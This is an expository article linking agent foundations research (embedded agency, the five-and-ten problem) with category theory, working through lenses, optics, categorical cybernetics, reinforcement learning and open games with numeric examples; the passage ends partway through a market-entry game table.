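# Category theory and compositional mathematics in the theory of agents

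## What agent foundations asked and what compositional mathematics is

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they should reason and act. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The field grew up largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers doubted that anyone could make a very capable AI system safe without understanding, at least in theory, how such a system works. Category theory is a branch of pure mathematics, dating from the 1940s, about how things combine. Over roughly the past decade, some mathematicians have used it to describe games, learning, inference and control as open components, with inputs and outputs that a modeller can connect to other components.

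Agent foundations and compositional mathematics began separately and fit together imperfectly, but they share a problem about parts and wholes. An agent consists of parts, and a society consists of agents. In both cases, it matters which facts about the parts remain true, or at least informative, once the parts interact.

### The four problem groups

Most theories of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that a short program can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.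 A real agent is an embedded agent, which means that it is part of the world it reasons about, it is smaller than that world, and things in that world can model it or change it. Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting difficulties into four groups but warn that the groups are entangled.

Decision theory is the problem of how an agent should choose when it is part of the world it acts in. Textbook optimisation starts from a function that gives a reward for each action, then selects the action with the highest reward. An embedded agent has no such function, because its own choice is a fact about the world, and it is unclear what "if I had acted otherwise" means when the agent can predict its own behaviour or the world contains copies of it.

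The problem of embedded world-models is that an agent has to fit its model of the world inside a small part of that world. Its hypotheses then don't include the true world, which undermines many of the theoretical guarantees for Bayesian learning (reweighting hypotheses as evidence comes in). The agent also has to handle uncertainty about logic and move between models of the same world at different levels of detail.

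In robust delegation, an agent builds a more intelligent successor, or improves itself, and wants the result to keep serving its goals. The agent must trust reasoning it cannot follow step by step. The successor has to learn those goals from a predecessor that is less intelligent, open to manipulation and perhaps wrong about what the world consists of.

Subsystem alignment is about conflict within a single agent. A sub-agent whose only task is to make money for a larger project may propose plans that ruin the project. Sub-agents can also arise by accident, since a search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that optimises for something else.

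MIRI's researchers approached these problems mainly by using logic and probability to study single idealised agents. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and "Vingean reflection" (reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself) as the topics under highly reliable agent design. Demski and Garrabrant work through one example, the five-and-ten problem, in which a program must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "taking the five yields x and taking the ten yields y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

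Given enough time to search, this program takes the five. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", and suppose P has a proof. The program finds the proof and takes the five, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the ten, and in logic a conditional with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program's own logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can prove P. The proof therefore exists, and the program acts on it.

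The result is exact and strange, and it concerns a single program whose world is four lines of code. Other agents appear on MIRI's list mostly as complications for one agent's reasoning. The research relied mainly on logic and probability, but there were exceptions. For example, Garrabrant later used a construction from category theory, in his work on Cartesian frames, to describe the division between an agent and its environment.

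### Categories, functors and string diagrams

*Quantum picturalism* (Coecke, 2009) introduces the mathematics through cooking. The objects are a raw potato, a boiled potato and a salted boiled potato. Boiling is an arrow from the raw potato to the boiled one, and salting is an arrow from the boiled potato to the salted one. Since boiling ends where salting starts, the two compose into the arrow "boil, then salt". A category is a collection of objects and of arrows between them, with a rule for composing arrows end to end. The rule has to be associative, so "boil then salt" followed by mashing is the same process as boiling followed by "salt then mash". Every object also has a do-nothing arrow, and composing it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) describes the requirement in everyday terms as a chain of chains being itself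 a long chain.

A kitchen can also do two things at once. Write f ⊗ h for boiling a potato while frying a carrot, and g ∘ f for boiling the potato and then salting it. A category with both operations, in which the order of things side by side can be swapped freely, is a symmetric monoidal category. Its central law relates "then" to "while". With k for peppering the carrot, it reads:

(g ∘ f) ⊗ (k ∘ h) = (g ⊗ k) ∘ (f ⊗ h)

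On the left side of the law, one cook boils and then salts the potato while another fries and then peppers the carrot. On the right, the cooks boil and fry at the same time, then salt and pepper at the same time. Mathematicians draw such processes as string diagrams, with a box for each step and a wire for each thing that passes between steps. Both sides of the law give the same drawing, two boxes in a row on each of two parallel wires, so people working with the diagrams don't need to invoke it. Coecke reports a theorem that an equation between diagrams follows from the rules for redrawing them exactly when the corresponding formula follows from the axioms, so a drawing can serve as a proof. The argument isn't specific to cooking, and Coecke notes that the steps could instead be computer programs, chemical reactions or mathematical proofs.

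A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves composition and identities. Suppose each step in the kitchen uses ingredients with a fixed total price. Numbers form a category with a single object, where the arrows are the numbers and composition is addition. The map from each step to its price is then a functor, because the price of "boil, then salt" is the sum of the two steps' prices and doing nothing is free.

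The natural rule for elapsed time, which adds the times of steps in sequence and takes the longer time for steps side by side, conflicts with the law above. Suppose the potato needs 20 minutes of boiling and then 5 of frying, and the carrot needs 5 minutes of frying and then 15 of roasting. Two cooks working independently finish in 25 minutes, the longer of 25 and 20. If both must finish their first steps before either goes on, the meal takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. The law treats these two schedules as one process, so the rule cannot assign that process a single time. A modeller who cares about waiting needs a category that distinguishes the two schedules. Much of the skill in the subject lies in choosing a category, and so choosing which differences to ignore.

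### What "compositional" means

People use the word loosely. The most exact definition for present purposes comes from Spivak (2017), in *An Operadic Approach to Compositionality*, who separates composition, the assembling of many things into one, from compositionality, which belongs to ways of analysing things. Let A be an analysis that assigns an attribute to every system, and let φ be an arrangement of the parts x₁, …, xₙ. The analysis is compositional if there is a matching rule φ′ for combining attributes such that

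A(φ(x₁, …, xₙ)) = φ′(A(x₁), …, A(xₙ))

for every arrangement and every choice of parts. In Spivak's own summary, "analyzing commutes with assembling." One of his examples is the set of steady states of a dynamical system, the states in which it stays put. Written as matrices, the steady states of the components yield those of the whole by matrix arithmetic.

The definition also gives a test for when an attribute is not compositional. It fails if two assemblies have the same arrangement and their parts have the same attributes, but the attribute differs between the wholes. Fong and Spivak's simplest example has three sites on a power grid, North, Middle and South, and the attribute is whether a plan links North to South. One plan links North to Middle and another links Middle to South. Neither links North to South, but the two plans laid over each other do. Two blank plans don't link North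 to South either, and they still don't when laid over each other. The answers for the parts are "no" and "no" in both cases, but the answers for the wholes differ, so no rule can work out the whole's answer from the parts' answers. The attribute is therefore not compositional, although the plans themselves can be combined.

This is also the difference between compositional and modular. A design is modular if people can build it by connecting separate parts at their interfaces. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) speak of modular design and compositional analysis, and they reserve the term "compositionality theorem" for a method of deriving facts about a composite system from facts about its components and the process that connects them. The power plans are modular, but the question about North and South is not compositional. Conversely, *Compositional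 Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) points out that programmers can write tangled code even in a language where a program's behaviour follows from its individual statements.

Researchers disagree about what a failure of compositionality amounts to. Jules Hedges, one of the founders of compositional game theory, calls emergent effects the opposite of compositionality and a barrier to scientific understanding (quoted in Squishy Computer's *Compositional components, emergent protocols*). *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* treats emergence as unavoidable and often desirable, and aims to control it. Part of the disagreement disappears once one specifies which property is meant. *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* (2016) uses total mass as its standard example of a compositional property, since masses add, and the resonance of an electrical circuit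 as its standard example of an emergent one. An ideal coil or capacitor has no resonant frequency on its own, but an engineer can calculate the circuit's resonant frequency from the coil's inductance and the capacitor's capacitance. A property that is not compositional on its own may therefore be compositional as part of a richer description.

Other fields use the word "compositional" differently. Linguists call a language compositional when the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its words and the rules that combine them, which is close to Spivak's sense. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) instead measures how much additional information it takes to describe a whole, given descriptions of its parts. This measure helps little in deciding whether a guarantee about the parts also holds for the whole.

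### Lax functors, or what a bound is worth

Many descriptions fall between composing exactly and not composing at all. For example, a plan might have two stages, with a preparation station handing potatoes, whole or diced, to a cooking station. The plan is judged by the minutes of labour it takes.

| Potatoes handed over | Preparation | Cooking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Diced | 5 | 15 | 20 |

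Suppose we optimise each station separately and find the lowest figure it can guarantee. For preparation this is 2, achieved by leaving the potatoes whole. For cooking it is 40, because the cooking station can't control how the potatoes arrive. These add up to 42. A planner who sees both stages dices the potatoes and gets a total of 20.

The inequality is an instance of a general pattern. Define the guaranteed cost of a stage as the lowest cost it can guarantee on the worst input it might receive. A joint planner can always copy what the separately optimised stages would do, so the guaranteed cost of the whole is never higher than the sum of the stages' guaranteed costs, and it is often lower. The map from stages to guaranteed costs is therefore a lax functor, which means it preserves composition only up to a comparison in one direction. *Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic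 and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case. With a lax functor, information about the components yields some information about the whole. With an oplax functor the comparison runs the other way, and with a strong functor the components and the whole determine each other completely.

The kitchen also has an oplax description. Suppose each station reports the labour it needs for its most convenient input: 2 for preparation and 15 for cooking. The sum, 17, is a lower bound on the true total of 20. The two descriptions together place the total between 17 and 42. How useful these bounds are depends on the purpose. If the numbers measured harm instead of labour, the upper bound of 42 would be a valid but overly cautious safety guarantee, while the lower bound would not guarantee safety at all.

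The stations can also close the gap by reporting more. If each station supplies its whole column of the table, the planner adds the columns row by row, takes the smaller total and gets exactly 20, but the reports grow with the number of things that might cross the interface. Preparation can also make the right choice itself if the cooking costs are sent back to it. Lenses, which are pairs of maps that run in opposite directions, describe this backward flow of information.

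Laxness can arise even when each summary is careful. Puca and colleagues consider open graphs, networks with marked entry and exit points, and record which entries connect to which exits. In their example, a graph G has one entry and shares three points with a graph H, which has one exit. Inside G the entry reaches only point 1, and inside H only point 3 reaches the exit, so the combined records show no path from entry to exit. But the joined graph has one, which runs through G to point 1, back through H to point 2, through G again to point 3, and through H to the exit. Each record correctly lists every connection from one side of its graph to the other, but omits the links between shared points that let the path double back once the graphs are joined. Agents that respond to one another routinely produce such loops. Toby St Clere Smithe's thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional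 Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), likewise interprets laxness as a sign that some systems on the combined interface do not arise from placing separate systems side by side.

### Who does this work

The community is small and its members move between groups. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez 2025) describes part of it. The Topos Institute, a mathematics institute in Berkeley with a British branch, employs Libkind, Myers and others who work on general theories of systems. Hedges and Neil Ghani belong to the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a non-profit whose members design programming languages based on category theory. The CyberCat Institute, which overlaps with that group, develops open games and related models of control. Smithe works on approximate Bayesian inference at the company VERSES. Manuel Baltieri and colleagues, whose background is in artificial life and control theory, study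 when a system can be said to model its surroundings. Much of the recent money comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme has funded the Topos and Glasgow groups and probability theorists and logicians at several universities.

Most of this work did not begin as research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Open games came out of economics and computer science. St Clere Smithe (2021) describes starting in computational neuroscience and growing dissatisfied because nobody could say how its models related to each other or could be connected. Libkind and Myers built their framework for all kinds of systems, from differential equations to electrical circuits. Baez wrote in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (2026), a forum thread that a user called Moby-Dick opened, that even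 the ARIA programme is not exactly about alignment. He described its aim as letting people tell an AI system precisely what they want and check that it does precisely that. Jonty Male replied in the thread that agent foundations increasingly uses the tools of applied category theory.

Agent foundations and compositional mathematics are difficult to combine. Libkind and Myers start from the idea that a system interacts with its environment only through its interface. The first difficulty Demski and Garrabrant list for embedded agents is that such agents have no well-defined input and output channels. A method that starts by drawing the boundary may assume away part of the problem, or it may be flexible enough to let the boundary move. Two questions therefore apply to the constructions that follow: what does the compositional method offer that MIRI's logic and probability did not, and how much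 have the people working on it delivered so far?

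## Lenses as a model of action and feedback

In the kitchen example, the preparation station could make the right choice once the cooking costs travelled back to it. Many systems that act have this two-way pattern. A player makes a move and receives a payoff, and a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers) makes a prediction and receives a correction. A lens treats the two directions as one arrow. Its forward map takes an input in X to an output in Y. Its backward map takes the input together with feedback on the output, and returns feedback on the input. With X′ and Y′ for the two kinds of feedback:

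f : X → Y  and  f* : X × Y′ → X′

Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, use this definition and the following rule for composition. Suppose a second lens (g, g*) runs from Y to Z. The composite sends x forward to g(f(x)), and its backward map is

(x, z′) ↦ f*(x, g*(f(x), z′))

This is easiest to read from the inside out. The composite first computes f(x), the input to the second lens. Then g* turns feedback on the final output into feedback on f(x), and f* turns that into feedback on x. Lenses form a category under this rule and can also be composed in parallel, so string diagrams can represent them.

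### The chain rule

Let f(x) = 3x and g(y) = y², and let each backward map multiply the incoming feedback by the derivative, so that f*(x, y′) = 3y′ and g*(y, z′) = 2yz′. Starting from x = 2, the forward pass gives 6 and then 36. If the feedback at the output is 1, the backward pass gives 2 × 6 × 1 = 12 and then 3 × 12 = 36. Composing the lenses applies the chain rule from calculus, so the result matches the derivative of the composite function 9x² at x = 2, which is 18 × 2 = 36.

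The example also shows why the backward map needs the original input. Squaring sends both 6 and −6 to 36, but the feedback on the input is 12 in the first case and −12 in the second. Someone who knew only the output and the feedback on it could not tell whether to raise or lower the input.

Cruttwell and colleagues record that pairing every smooth function with its backward derivative map gives a functor from functions to lenses. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for working out how to correct each layer of a network, amounts to composing these lenses. The functor is strict, unlike the lax examples in the previous section. By the test in that section, a function and its derivative together are compositional, but the derivative alone is not. For example, x and x + 1 have the same derivative, 1, but their squares have different derivatives, 2x and 2x + 2.

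### Parameters and one step of learning

A learner has to change the function itself. The Para construction makes room for this by letting an arrow from X to Y carry its own space of parameters P, so that the arrow is a map P × X → Y. When two such arrows compose, the composite keeps both sets of parameters. Applied to lenses, the construction gives parametrised lenses, whose backward maps return feedback on the parameter as well as on the input:

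f : P × X → Y  and  f* : P × X × Y′ → P′ × X′

If a parameter p replaces the fixed 3 in the example, the learner becomes f(p, x) = px. With p starting at 3, it predicts 6 for the input 2. If the correct answer is 10, the loss, which measures the error, is half the squared difference, or 8. Cruttwell and colleagues treat the loss as another parametrised lens, with the correct answer as its parameter. They supply the learning rate as a negative number, here −0.1, to the loss lens's backward map, which returns −0.1 × (6 − 10) = 0.4. The learner's backward map multiplies this by x to get a change of 0.8 for the parameter, and by p to get a change of 1.2 for the input.

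The update rule, which applies these proposed changes, is another lens. Its forward map passes p to the learner, and its backward map takes p and the proposed change p′ to p + p′. The new parameter is 3.8, the new prediction is 7.6, and the loss has fallen from 8 to 2.88.

Attaching the update rule is an instance of reparametrisation, which replaces one parameter space with another along a map between them. More elaborate training methods use different lenses as the update rule. In Nesterov momentum, for example, the update rule stores earlier changes, and its forward map gives the learner a look-ahead value of the parameter instead of its current value. Reparametrisation can also make two parts of a network share parameters. The forward map copies one parameter to both parts, and the backward map adds their two corrections.

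A modeller can also attach the update rule to the input. The parameter then stays at 3, the input moves from 2 to 3.2, and the prediction becomes 9.6. Cruttwell and colleagues describe deep dreaming this way. In that technique, a programmer repeatedly alters a picture so that a trained classifier scores it higher for "cat".

Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras gave an earlier account of backpropagation in *Backprop as Functor* (2017). They built the loss and the gradient step into the functor, so they had to assume that a derivative of the loss was invertible, a condition that practitioners don't impose. Cruttwell and colleagues removed this condition by making the loss and the update rule separate components. Their version also covers Boolean circuits, where adding a correction means flipping bits. They wrote a small Python library with this design and used it to train a handwritten-digit classifier,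 whose accuracy was comparable to that of the same model in Keras, a mainstream toolkit.

### Optics, for data that cannot be copied

The composition rule for lenses uses x twice and computes f(x) a second time on the way back. This is harmless for ordinary functions, because f(x) comes out the same both times, but a random process can give a different result the second time. Suppose a gambler tosses a fair coin to choose between two slot machines, plays the chosen one, wins, and wants to credit the win to that machine. Under the lens formula, the gambler tosses the coin again on the backward pass instead of reusing the first result, and half the time credits the machine that nobody played.

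An optic solves this by keeping a record. Its forward map produces an output together with a stored record M, called the residual, and its backward map uses the record in place of the original input:

X → M ⊗ Y  and  M ⊗ Y′ → X′

The gambler's record is the result of the toss. Two optics count as the same if they differ only in whether some processing of the record happens before storage or after retrieval, since the difference can't be observed from outside. Where data can be copied freely, optics reduce to lenses, because storing x itself is enough. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) interpret this record, called the residual, as an agent's private state, a memory that ties the feedback to the action that caused it.

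### One form for learners, players and controllers

Hedges pointed out in *From open learners to open games* (2019) that the mathematics of composable learners closely resembles that of composable games, with strategies in place of parameters and best responses in place of updates. *Backprop as Functor* had already sketched a precise relation, in which lenses are learners without parameters and learners are a special kind of game.

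Capucci and colleagues propose that many systems that interact with an environment while a controller steers them are parametrised optics. Information flows in both directions between the system and its environment, and the controller supplies the parameter and receives feedback on it. They call the study of such systems categorical cybernetics.

| System | Parameter | Forward | Backward | What sets the parameter |
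|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Weights | Prediction | Correction | Gradient step |
| Player | Strategy | Move | Payoff | Best response |
| Reinforcement learner | Table of values | Action | Reward and next state | Value update |

One of their examples, the generative adversarial network, is both a learner and a game. A generator network produces images, and a discriminator network assigns each image a cost, which should be low for realistic ones. The two networks receive the same training signal about the generated images and are opposed only because the generator's update rule moves down the gradient while the discriminator's moves up.

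The last column of the table marks a gap in the claim, which Capucci and colleagues acknowledge. A parametrised optic on its own has no mechanism that turns feedback into a new parameter. They add an update rule for machine learning and, for game theory, a condition on which choices satisfy a player. The next section covers that condition with open games.

*Diegetic representation of feedback in open games* (Capucci, 2022) points out that learners and players also differ in where they get their counterfactual information. A learner gets it from inside the system, since the derivative gives the change in loss for a small move in any direction. A player in the 2021 construction works out from outside the system what other moves would have earned. Capucci proposes sending back a function that gives the change in payoff for every alternative move. Players then get their counterfactual information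 from inside the system, as learners do, but the feedback they receive is much larger.

In both versions, a lens has a forward map that is defined for every input, so "what would have happened otherwise" already has an answer. An embedded agent lacks that answer, which is the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem. Capucci and colleagues also say that agency, as they use the word, belongs to the model of a system and not to the system itself. A modeller can move the boundary between agent and world by regrouping a map's inputs, which produces a different parametrised map, but the construction provides no method for finding where the agent is.

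### Reinforcement learning as parametrised optics

The 2021 paper works out only neural networks and games. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) treats controllers more fully. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by choosing actions and tries to maximise its long-run reward. Most methods estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there, and repeatedly improve the estimate. Suppose the agent's current policy leads from state s to a reward of 2 and a new state with an estimated value of 10, and that rewards one step later count for 0.9 as much. The improved estimate for s is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

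This step, called a Bellman update, is composition with an optic. The forward map takes a state to a random next state and reward, and keeps the reward as the residual. The backward map takes the value v of the next state and returns the expected reward plus 0.9v. A value function is also an optic that takes in a state and returns a number. Joining it to the end of the Bellman optic gives the improved value function.

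Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto then place this optic inside a larger one that represents the learner. The larger optic's forward map turns a table of values into a policy for acting, and its backward map uses the Bellman update to turn experience into a correction to the table. Several families of algorithms fit this pattern:

- In dynamic programming, the agent has a perfect model of the environment, so the backward map needs no experience from outside.
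- Monte Carlo methods use the total reward from whole episodes and ignore existing estimates.
- Temporal-difference methods combine a little experience with existing estimates.
- Actor-critic methods train a policy and a value estimate together, each with its own backward map.

The diagrams also show the difference between similar methods such as SARSA and Q-learning, two temporal-difference methods that keep a value for each state-action pair. Suppose that in the new state the table gives 10 for the action the agent actually takes next and 20 for the best action available. SARSA moves its estimate towards 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and Q-learning moves it towards 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. In the diagram for SARSA, the policy that acts also supplies the action used in the update, while in the diagram for Q-learning the update uses a second, internal policy.

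Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that policy improvement, which picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state, is not composition with any optic. It can still appear as an ordinary function inside the learner's forward map. The optics therefore describe how value estimates are passed backward, but not how the agent compares its options, which must be supplied separately.

### Categorical deep learning

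Later work moved from how networks train to how people design them. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that deep learning lacks a good connection between theories of the constraints a network must satisfy and theories of the operations it performs. They propose to derive both kinds of theory from algebraic structures in a category of parametrised maps.

A network for two-pixel images gives the idea. A linear layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights. Suppose the designer requires that swapping the input pixels should simply swap the outputs. The layer must then have the form

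(x₁, x₂) ↦ (ax₁ + bx₂, bx₁ + ax₂)

with only two free weights. Geometric deep learning, an established theory, derives many architectures from symmetries in this way. Gavranović and colleagues recover its constraints and go beyond symmetries, which are always reversible, to structures from computer science that need not be. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a list. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time with the same weights, has a shape that follows from this definition.

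According to Baez, the start-up Symbolica, where Gavranović and Lessard worked, received a further $30 million from investors after adopting the paper's approach, and hired several category theorists. Its founder preferred a different approach and later fired some of them.

Other papers have built on the same category. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) translates logical theories into network designs, and *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) defines a functor that compiles algebraic specifications into networks. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) describes and implements the structure of network architectures but leaves differentiability, and therefore training, to later work.

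The most detailed application is to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), written with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, classifies 382 methods from 138 papers by treating each as a map from a small parameter space into the space of all the model's weights. Some of the results are directly useful. LoRA, a widely used method, changes a large matrix of weights by adding a matrix of rank at most r (one with at most r independent rows). Li and colleagues prove that LoRA cannot reach a change of rank above 2r from any starting point that leaves the original model intact. They also prove that a variant called LoRA+ is, under stated conditions, plain LoRA with one setting multiplied by a constant.

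### What the shared form leaves open

The parametrised lens fixes how corrections travel, but other properties of a learner, such as whether it converges, depend on what fills the lens, including the learning rate. In the worked example, each step at learning rate 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.6, so the predictions approach 10. With the same wiring and a learning rate of 0.6, each step multiplies the error by −1.4, so the predictions swing to 15.6, then to 2.16, and keep getting further from 10. *Backprop as Functor* explicitly does not require learners to converge. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto also set convergence aside. The usual convergence proof for Bellman updates relies on a distance between value functions that shrinks at every step, and their optics do not include such a distance.

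Two descriptions of the same model can also train differently. If the weight in the worked example is written as 2q instead of p, with q starting at 1.5, the learner can represent the same functions as before and its first prediction is still 6. But one step at learning rate 0.1 now takes the weight from 3 to 6.2, instead of to 3.8. Li and colleagues make the general point that methods that are isomorphic as maps may train differently, and they therefore add a measure of distance and the details of the optimiser to their description.

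Spivak (2026), in *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, uses one lens-based notation for gradient descent and for physical systems, then adds an "integrator", which specifies what the system stores and how it updates. For a network of particles joined by springs, the diagram yields a discrete wave equation if the system stores positions and momenta. If it stores only positions, the same diagram and energy function yield a discrete heat equation. A diagram without its integrator therefore does not determine even the general character of the behaviour, such as whether a disturbance keeps moving as a wave or spreads out like heat.

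Generalisation depends on facts that are not in the lens. The learner in the worked example, trained only on the input 2 and the answer 10, settles at p = 5. Every correction during training is the same whether the true rule is 5x or x + 8. The learner is right for every input if the rule is 5x, but if it is x + 8, the learner predicts 15 for the input 3, where the answer is 11.

Proponents can accept all of this and still defend the lens form. Cruttwell and colleagues claim that it shows which ingredients gradient-based learning needs, describes them uniformly, and lets an engineer replace one without rewriting the others. Their working code supports that claim. On this view, convergence theorems apply to particular choices of component. Spivak, for instance, proves that for closed systems of springs, each step of the version with momentum exactly preserves a geometric quantity physicists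 use to characterise such motion.

A second reply is that a system's structure can guarantee some properties whatever the system learns. The two-pixel layer respects the swap for every value of a and b, so no training data can break the symmetry. Similarly, Li and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, fine-tuning methods that only rotate a weight matrix never change the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs. The Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, the CyberCat Institute of the previous section, would like to extend such guarantees to goals. Its post "Learning with Invariant Preferences" proposes architectures for systems that would act to bring about or avoid certain states of the world no matter what they learned.

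That is much harder to guarantee than a symmetry. Swapping two pixels is an operation on the network's own inputs, so a designer can check that the network respects the symmetry by looking at the network alone. But the network gets information about the state of the world only through its inputs and what it has learned to infer from them. A fixed preference over internal representations would guarantee the intended behaviour only if those representations kept matching the world as the system learned, and the network's architecture cannot ensure that.

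## Open games and how games are joined

An open game is a parametrised lens with a rule for what the player does with the payoffs the lens carries back. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues introduced open games in *Compositional Game Theory* (2016) so that economists could build large models out of small ones. They learned of the connection with lenses only afterwards, from Jeremy Gibbons.

Game theorists usually look for Nash equilibria. A list of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The equilibria of a whole game do not follow from the equilibria of its parts. For example, a firm's decision whether to enter a market has no best move on its own, because the best move depends on how the firm already there will respond. The entrant should stay out if the incumbent will start a price war and enter if the incumbent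 will share the market.

Repeating a game can also create equilibria that are not chains of one-round equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect. If they repeat the game forever, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, but chaining one-round equilibria gives only defection.

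Ghani and colleagues solve this by describing a component with a function that gives its equilibria in every possible context, much as each station in the kitchen example reported its costs for every possible input. A context contains the relevant information about the rest of the system, namely the state the component receives and how its output will be rewarded.

### The four parts of an open game

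An open game receives an observation from a set X and outputs a move from a set Y. It then receives a payoff, or utility, from a set R, and passes a payoff from a set S back to whatever came before it. The payoff that it passes back is its coutility. The game has four parts:

- Σ ("capital sigma") is the set of strategies. If the game has several players, each element of Σ lists a strategy for every player.
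- P : Σ × X → Y is the play function. It takes a strategy and an observation and returns a move.
- C : Σ × X × R → S is the coutility function. It takes a strategy, an observation and the payoff received, and returns the payoff to pass back.
- E is the equilibrium function. It takes a context (x, k) and returns the strategies that are in equilibrium there.

In the context (x, k), x is the observation and k : Y → R gives the payoff for each possible move. The formula σ ∈ E(x, k) means that the strategy σ is an equilibrium in this context. The 2016 definition uses a best-response relation instead of E, and an equilibrium is then a strategy profile that is a best response to itself.

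The smallest open game with a choice is a single decision. Its strategies are functions from observations to moves, its play function applies the strategy, and the game passes nothing back. A strategy σ is an equilibrium in the context (x, k) if the move σ(x) maximizes k. For any fixed strategy, the play function P and coplay function C of an open game are the two maps of a lens, so an open game is a family of lenses, one for each strategy, plus an equilibrium function.

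### Two ways to join games

In sequential composition, a second game observes the first game's move, and the second game's coutility becomes the first game's utility. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the parts of the two games. Play and coutility compose as lenses do. A strategy for the composite is a pair (σ, τ), "sigma and tau", and it is an equilibrium in the context (x, k) when

σ ∈ E₁(x, k′)  and  τ ∈ E₂(P₁(σ, x), k)

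where k′(y) = C₂(τ, y, k(P₂(τ, y)))

The condition on τ evaluates τ at P₁(σ, x), the move the first game makes when it observes x and follows σ. The condition on σ uses k′, which gives the first game's predicted payoff for each move y. In the formula for k′, read from the inside out, P₂(τ, y) is the second game's response to y, k gives the surroundings' reward for that response, and C₂ turns the reward into a payoff for the first game.

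τ stays fixed throughout this calculation while y varies. Hedges (2017) observes in *Morphisms of open games* that the players in each component reason as though they knew the strategies in the other component, so the way games compose builds in Nash equilibrium as the solution concept. Treating another player's strategy as known and fixed is awkward when one player is a copy or a predictor of the other.

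In parallel composition, the games observe x₁ and x₂ separately, and k takes both moves and returns a pair of payoffs. The pair (σ, τ) is an equilibrium when

σ ∈ E₁(x₁, k₁)  and  τ ∈ E₂(x₂, k₂)

Here k₁(y₁) is the first payoff in k(y₁, P₂(τ, x₂)). It is the payoff that the move y₁ would produce in the first game if the strategy in the second game were held fixed at τ. The function k₂ gives the corresponding payoffs for the second game.

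Two decisions side by side, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs as k, give the familiar result that both players defect. If both players cooperate, k₁ assigns 2 to cooperating and 3 to defecting, so cooperating fails the test. If both defect, k₁ assigns 0 to cooperating and 1 to defecting, so defecting passes, and the same holds for k₂. The dilemma arises only when the payoffs connect the two decisions.

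Ghani and colleagues show that open games form a symmetric monoidal category under these rules, as long as two games count as the same when their strategies match one to one and behave alike. Oddly, this convention makes the prisoner's dilemma the same closed game as one person's choice among four prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, because each has four strategy profiles, exactly one of which is always the best response. Hedges avoids this problem by keeping track of maps between games.

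### The market-entry game

Suppose that if the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent either fights, which gives each firm −1, or accommodates, which gives each firm 1.

One open game is the entrant's decision. The entrant observes nothing, chooses "out" or "in", and receives a number. The other contains the incumbent's decision and the payoffs. The incumbent observes the entrant's move, and the strategies are the plans "fight if the entrant comes in" and "accommodate if the entrant comes in". This game's coutility is the entrant's payoff. Its equilibrium function accepts a plan if no other plan would give the incumbent more after the observed move. After "in", it accepts only accommodating, which gives the incumbent 1, while fighting gives −1. After "out", it accepts both plans, because the incumbent gets 2 either way.

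When the two games are composed in sequence, the entrant faces k′(out) = 0 whatever the incumbent plans. The value of k′(in) is −1 if the incumbent plans to fight and 1 if it plans to accommodate. There are four profiles to test.

| Entrant, incumbent | Is the entrant's move best? | Is the plan best at the move actually made? | Is the plan best after every move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, fight | Yes | Yes | No |
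| Out, accommodate | No | Yes | Yes |
| In, fight | No | No | No |
| In, accommodate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

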